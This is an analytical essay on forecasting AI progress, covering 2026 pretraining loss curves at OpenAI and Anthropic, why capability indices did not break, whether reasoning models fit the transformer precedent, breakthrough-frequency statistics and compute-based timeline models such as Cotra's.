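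The internal model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the fall had not stopped by November. This is only weak evidence against a backlog, because gw's account already includes several successive scale-ups. The efficiency of OpenAI's small-scale experiments over time would be more informative. If it improved steadily throughout 2024 and 2025, the bend reflects when the company applied its research, whereas a sudden acceleration in 2026 would mean that research itself sped up. Training dates and compute for each model would also help distinguish the effects of late releases and larger runs from those of better methods.

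Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those discoveries. If so, the loss curve could steepen again for a reason unrelated to the faster fall in 2026, and a forecaster who had attributed the 2026 change to AI research would struggle to distinguish the two.

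Safety limits could create similar bends. Pachocki proposes that companies commit not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such a limit but warns that companies would keep improving their algorithms while it was in force. If the limit were later relaxed, a company could quickly apply the unused improvements and perhaps return close to its original trend. A chart of released models would then show a plateau followed by a steep fall, even if research had continued at the same speed throughout.

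### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic published its own pretraining loss curve on 4 December, in reply to OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR wrote in an update to its November analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies use different test data, so their losses and slopes can't be compared directly.

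The weaker bend at Anthropic fits gw's explanation reasonably well. If much of OpenAI's sevenfold change came from catching up after a plateau, a company without a plateau should have a smaller change. But delays at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also started falling faster. A cause common to both companies, such as new hardware or help from AI systems, may explain that, or the faster fall at Anthropic may be noise.

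Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study of scaling laws, and Chinchilla later corrected that study's rule for model size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but it has drawbacks as the basis for a safety limit. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability, including on the ECI, but hardly changed loss. A limit on loss alone would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

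### Why capability scores did not bend in 2026

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sudden fall in loss should make capability scores rise faster. On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, published a short note on why this had not happened. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, has a break at the time of the one in OpenAI's loss. (The MCI also features in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's capability update from November.)

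The note's explanation is that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that reasons more effectively over a long answer can score higher even if its base model is hardly any better at predicting the next token. Both indices reflect this ability because they let models use output tokens flexibly, but base-model loss does not. At OpenAI, the balance between progress in base models and progress in using output tokens has shifted over time.

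OpenAI's models before 2026 illustrate this. The index values below are from Epoch AI's December 2025 data.

| Model | Release | Base-model loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.99 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Close to GPT-5.5's | 137 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Little different from GPT-4's | 152 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the capability score rose by 26 points with little change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than GPT-5.2 but scored 15 points lower. In an even closer comparison from Lorica, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

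Suppose, with invented numbers, that reasoning training first adds 12 points a year to a company's score and pre-training adds 2. Later, reasoning training adds 4 and pre-training adds 10. The score rises by 14 points a year throughout, while loss goes from nearly flat to falling steeply. This would explain the missing break in the score, but it requires progress from reasoning training to slow by about as much as progress from pre-training speeds up. Some offset is plausible because both compete for the same researchers and computing hardware, but an exact offset would be a coincidence. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its full reports.

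The capability scores may also be too noisy to show a moderate speed-up so soon. If their slope had risen from 14 to 20 points a year in February 2026, the extra gain by November would be about 4.5 points. The uncertainty interval for GPT-5.2 alone spans 8 points, from 149 to 157. Pooling scores across companies could also hide a change in slope at OpenAI, because an Anthropic model led the index by mid-2026.

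The trend for OpenAI's models breaks in 2024 on the ECI, as nostalgebraist pointed out, and in 2026 on pretraining loss. An analyst who had only the loss data would date the break to 17 months after o1-preview and see no sign of reasoning models. No single named invention accounts for the 2026 break, so a forecaster could not have predicted its timing even from a complete list of breakthroughs.

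## Whether the transformer precedent extends to reasoning models

After breaks in both capability scores and pretraining loss, a forecaster has to decide whether the old rate of progress is still usable. The main case for keeping it is an argument from precedent:

1. The data behind the old trend include the transformer.
2. The trend stayed smooth with the transformer in it.
3. Reasoning models are an advance of similar kind and size.
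4. The old rate therefore already allows for reasoning models.

Aaron Scher made a short version of this argument in the comments on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, comparing reasoning training with the switch to transformers. The conclusion also depends on advances of this size continuing to arrive about as often as they did in the old data, an assumption missing from the list.

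### The transformer in a smooth trend

Anson Ho and colleagues' language data include the transformer, but the ImageNet record-holders behind Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, which Cotra lengthened for her forecast, include no transformers. A defender can fairly object that nobody should apply an ImageNet rate to language models, but the language series covers only pre-training. Ho writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the other existing estimates don't fully capture progress in post-training either.

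The claim that the trend stayed smooth is weaker than it sounds, because the eight-month fit assumed a constant rate and its test for a change around 2017 could easily have missed one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their experiments that progress was "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

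The best reply is that a forecaster doesn't need to care why the measured trend was smooth. If large inventions always show up gradually in the data, because developers adopt them at different times and need years of growing compute to get the full benefit, then the next one should too, and extrapolation will work about as well as before. But this is true only while compute keeps growing, and only if another large invention arrives before the gains from the last one run out.

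### Similar size, different kind

The table compares the transformer and reasoning models with Chinchilla scaling, the other large advance in the LSTM experiments.

| | Transformer | Chinchilla scaling | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gain | 7x to 10x from published results, 77x from experiments extrapolated to 2017 compute | 3x to 4x in practice | About 10x, with estimates from 1x to 100x |
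| Dependence on scale | Grows with compute in small experiments | Grew until developers corrected the rule | Unknown at the frontier |
| Cost at use | No need for longer answers | Lower, because the models are smaller | Up to 30 times as many tokens per answer |
| Measure | Loss | Loss and benchmark scores | Benchmark scores |
| Effect on slope | No clear change, but a weak test | A one-time correction | Capability scores rose nearly twice as fast from 2024 |

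The transformer precedent fits reasoning models best in the size of the gain. A tenfold gain from reasoning models would be well within the range of estimates for the transformer, and at the bottom of the 10x to 50x that Josephson gives for the transformer at large scale. A defender of the precedent could even argue that reasoning models were the smaller advance.

The transformer precedent comes from a trend in loss that spans the arrival of the transformer. That trend can't already allow for reasoning models, because their improvement hardly shows up in loss. A forecaster could instead use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores ordinary and reasoning models on one scale. But Epoch AI's frontier series on that index starts in December 2021, when the leading language models were already transformers. The series includes the arrival of reasoning models but not that of the transformer, so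 a forecaster who uses it can't rely on the transformer precedent.

The clearest difference in kind between reasoning models and the transformer is the cost of using them. Scher's essay compares two Chinese models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which is a tenfold gain by that measure. But it was more expensive to use, because its price per token was similar and it generated many more tokens.

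The same problem affects scores for a single model. On an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 with extended thinking and 41 without. Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, so his estimate of algorithmic progress includes gains from extra inference. The commenter who had raised the issue explained that training compute used to be a good proxy for what a capability costs, but isn't for reasoning models.

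Scher's defense is that inference is usually cheap in absolute terms. He cites a study in which a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. If the question is whether a malicious user could do something at all, a 30-fold increase in a small cost hardly matters. The commenter agreed about dangerous tasks but thought models were still far from the point where these would be the main concern. The commenter also thought costs matter for the hardest tasks businesses currently pay for. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different forecasts.

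Another defense, from Matthew Barnett's essay for Epoch AI, is that in 2023 two of his colleagues had already listed five ways to trade training compute for inference compute. This makes reasoning models seem less novel, but the old trend still doesn't include them, because it leaves out techniques that use more compute on each answer.

Less is known about how the gain from reasoning depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a recent advance that may depend on scale, and in the small-model comparison of reasoning and ordinary training, reasoning became more competitive as models grew. If this continues at the frontier, reasoning models resemble the transformer more closely than the 10x figure suggests. That figure would then apply only to the first reasoning models, and the gain for later ones could be much larger.

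The effect of reasoning models on the rate of progress matters most to a forecaster. Capability scores rose faster after these models arrived, and a rate measured beforehand can't include that acceleration. A defender of the precedent can reply that the transformer may also have sped up progress temporarily while developers switched to it, and that averaging over a decade would have hidden this. The boost from reinforcement learning could prove temporary too.

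This is a good reply because it can be tested. If reasoning models are a repeat of the transformer in this sense, growth in capability scores should slow again. As of June 2026 it hadn't, and the industry's best scores were still on the line they had followed since September 2024. But a continued fast rise wouldn't settle the matter, because AI help with research could keep the rate high after the boost from reinforcement learning had faded.

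### How often large advances arrive

The unstated assumption about frequency is much harder to defend than any of the comparisons above. Suppose large advances arrive at random at a constant average rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. The language data cover 11 years, from 2012 to 2023, and include one such advance, the transformer. If λ is the expected number of such advances in 11 years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ) and the chance of at most one is e^(−λ)(1 + λ).

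A 95% interval for λ excludes values so low that even one advance would be very surprising, and values so high that only one would be. Setting each chance to 2.5% gives the two ends:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.03

e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.6.

One breakthrough in 11 years is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from one every two years to one every four centuries. If Chinchilla scaling counts as a second breakthrough, the interval is 0.2 to 7.2 expected breakthroughs per 11 years, or one every 18 months to one every 45 years.

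These intervals are almost useless for predicting whether a breakthrough will occur in the next five years. With one past event, the simple estimate of one breakthrough per 11 years gives a 37% chance of at least one in that time, but the interval gives a range of 1% to 92%. With two past events, the simple estimate gives 60%, and the range is 10% to 96%.

Extending the window to include a known breakthrough makes breakthroughs look more frequent than they are. A window that starts slightly earlier includes AlexNet, and one that ends in 2024 includes o1. Deciding in hindsight which advances were large enough to count has a similar effect.

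The defender's best evidence on how often large advances occur is Dario Amodei's remark about occasional 10x gains inside AI companies. It is also doubtful that the rate has stayed constant, because the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have grown so much. If large advances have become more frequent, the old average is too low. That would be a reason to expect faster progress, but the argument would no longer rest on precedent.

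The effect of misjudging how often breakthroughs like the transformer occur depends on the transformer's share of the old trend. Ho and colleagues' regression attributes about a fifth of the progress to it on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, a wrong guess would change the long-run rate only moderately. But if two changes supplied 88% of the progress, as in the LSTM experiments, the old rate would mostly be a guess about how often such changes occur.

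### What each choice does to a forecast

Forecasting models such as Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* use investment and hardware prices to calculate physical compute, then adjust it for algorithmic progress to get effective compute. In an example of this method with an invented target, a developer needs 100,000 times its present effective compute to reach some capability. Training compute grows 4.1x a year, and better algorithms halve the compute needed every 8.4 months. The 4.1x figure is a published estimate for notable models, which Gundlach and colleagues use.

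It is easiest to count in powers of ten. Growth in compute adds log₁₀(4.1), or 0.61, each year. Algorithms add log₁₀(2) × 12/8.4, or 0.43. The gap is five powers of ten, so the developer closes it in

5/(0.61 + 0.43) = 4.8 years.

A forecaster can then treat breakthroughs in several ways.

| Treatment (illustrative) | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Old rate with nothing added | 4.8 |
| Old rate minus the transformer's estimated gain (10.8-month halving time) | 5.3 |
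| Old rate plus a one-off gain of 10x | 3.8 |
| Algorithmic rate doubled for one year only | 4.4 |
| Algorithmic rate doubled permanently | 3.4 |
| Both a one-off 10x and a permanent doubling | 2.7 |

Doubling the rate here means halving the halving time, to 4.2 months. Algorithms then improve efficiency 7.2x a year instead of 2.7x.

In this example, a one-off 10x and a permanent doubling lead to dates only five months apart, so a forecaster could confuse them without much harm. The difference grows with the size of the gap. Astral Codex Ten describes Cotra's report as covering about twelve orders of magnitude, a gap that would take 11.5 years to close at the same growth rates. A one-off 10x would still save about one year, while a permanent doubling would save more than three.

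Applying the extra 10x is legitimate only if reasoning helps on the target task and the base rate excludes reasoning models. A rate estimated from capability scores since 2024 includes them.

A forecast can also account for reasoning by treating inference compute as a separate variable. By the rough exchange rate that Ord cites, 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about 100 times more training compute, so using *I* times the normal inference compute is worth a factor of about *I*^(2/3) in training compute. The developer then reaches the capability in 4.8 years at the normal cost per answer, in 3.9 years at 30 times that cost, and in 2.9 years at 1,000 times. The exchange rate comes from other systems and surely has limits, but a date for each cost is more useful than a single date because it separates the first expensive demonstration from the time when ordinary customers can afford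 the capability. This method has to drop the one-off 10x, since much of that gain came from longer answers and would be counted twice.

Compute growth matters more than any of these choices. If it slowed to 2x a year and algorithms kept improving at the old rate, closing the gap would take 6.8 years. But Gundlach and colleagues suspect that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, explains most of the measured algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, closing the gap would take 9.8 years.

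### Changes of method that no trend contains

All these forecasts assume that new methods will act like a multiplier on training compute. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejects that assumption. It is mostly an imaginary dialogue with past forecasters and with Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra produced her report. The Open Philanthropy character proposes to account for new methods by assuming that the compute required halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky answers that developers will reach general AI by finding an approach that uses computing power differently, rather than by making the present one more efficient, and that nobody can say in advance how much it will need.

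He then applies the halving time to the past and finds two of its implications implausible. If it were right, researchers limited to pre-transformer techniques could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice its compute, and researchers limited to the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its compute.

The GPT-2 example is mainly a problem for the slow rate. GPT-2 came out 20 months after the transformer paper, and a halving time of 8.4 months allows for a 5.2x gain over that period. That is not far below the 7.2x gain estimated for the transformer from published results, but far below the 77x estimated from experiments. The Go example is harder to explain with a faster rate, because deep networks barely worked in 2006 and couldn't make use of extra compute.

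In the comments, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the halving time is only an average. He said that ordinary progress is probably slower and breakthroughs are much faster, so the total is hard to predict because it depends heavily on whether and when breakthroughs happen. He thus defends the average as a summary of the past but concedes most of what Yudkowsky says about timing.

Cotra replied that her estimate covers what a good research team could achieve with an enormous budget and perhaps two to five years of work, including any techniques it invented in that time. She thought such a team could have matched GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more. Her definition avoids the absurd results, but it is difficult to check because nobody has run such a project. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown,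 also measured something different by retraining existing networks.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's method is better at bounding the date of transformative AI than at pinpointing it. He argued that once developers can afford to build such AI by brute force, someone will probably build it that way or by a cheaper route, so an unforeseen change of method can only bring the date forward. He therefore saw the estimate as a soft upper limit, useful mainly against the common view that transformative AI is far off.

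This works only if the brute-force route would succeed, which Yudkowsky doubted. He expected a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought a design fairly close to GPT would probably succeed with decades of further work.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review mostly agrees with Cotra's method. It says that no new paradigm had made the calculation irrelevant, and that the arrival of reasoning models was a kink in the trend, probably too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. When John Crox put newer estimates, including faster algorithmic progress, into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. The review also says Yudkowsky had a good reason to expect an earlier date, since either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would look for something better.

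Karnofsky's reply implies that an upper limit on the date needs a rate of progress that the field will reach even without another breakthrough, so it can't rest on an average that includes the transformer. In the example above, removing the transformer's estimated gain lengthens the time from 4.8 years to 5.3. Using the 1.57x a year that Patel and Han measured for better data and training recipes lengthens it to 6.2. A cautious latest date should therefore leave out large advances, as Cotra tried to do. A median estimate has to include them, which requires an assumption about how often they occur, and the historical record barely constrains that frequency.
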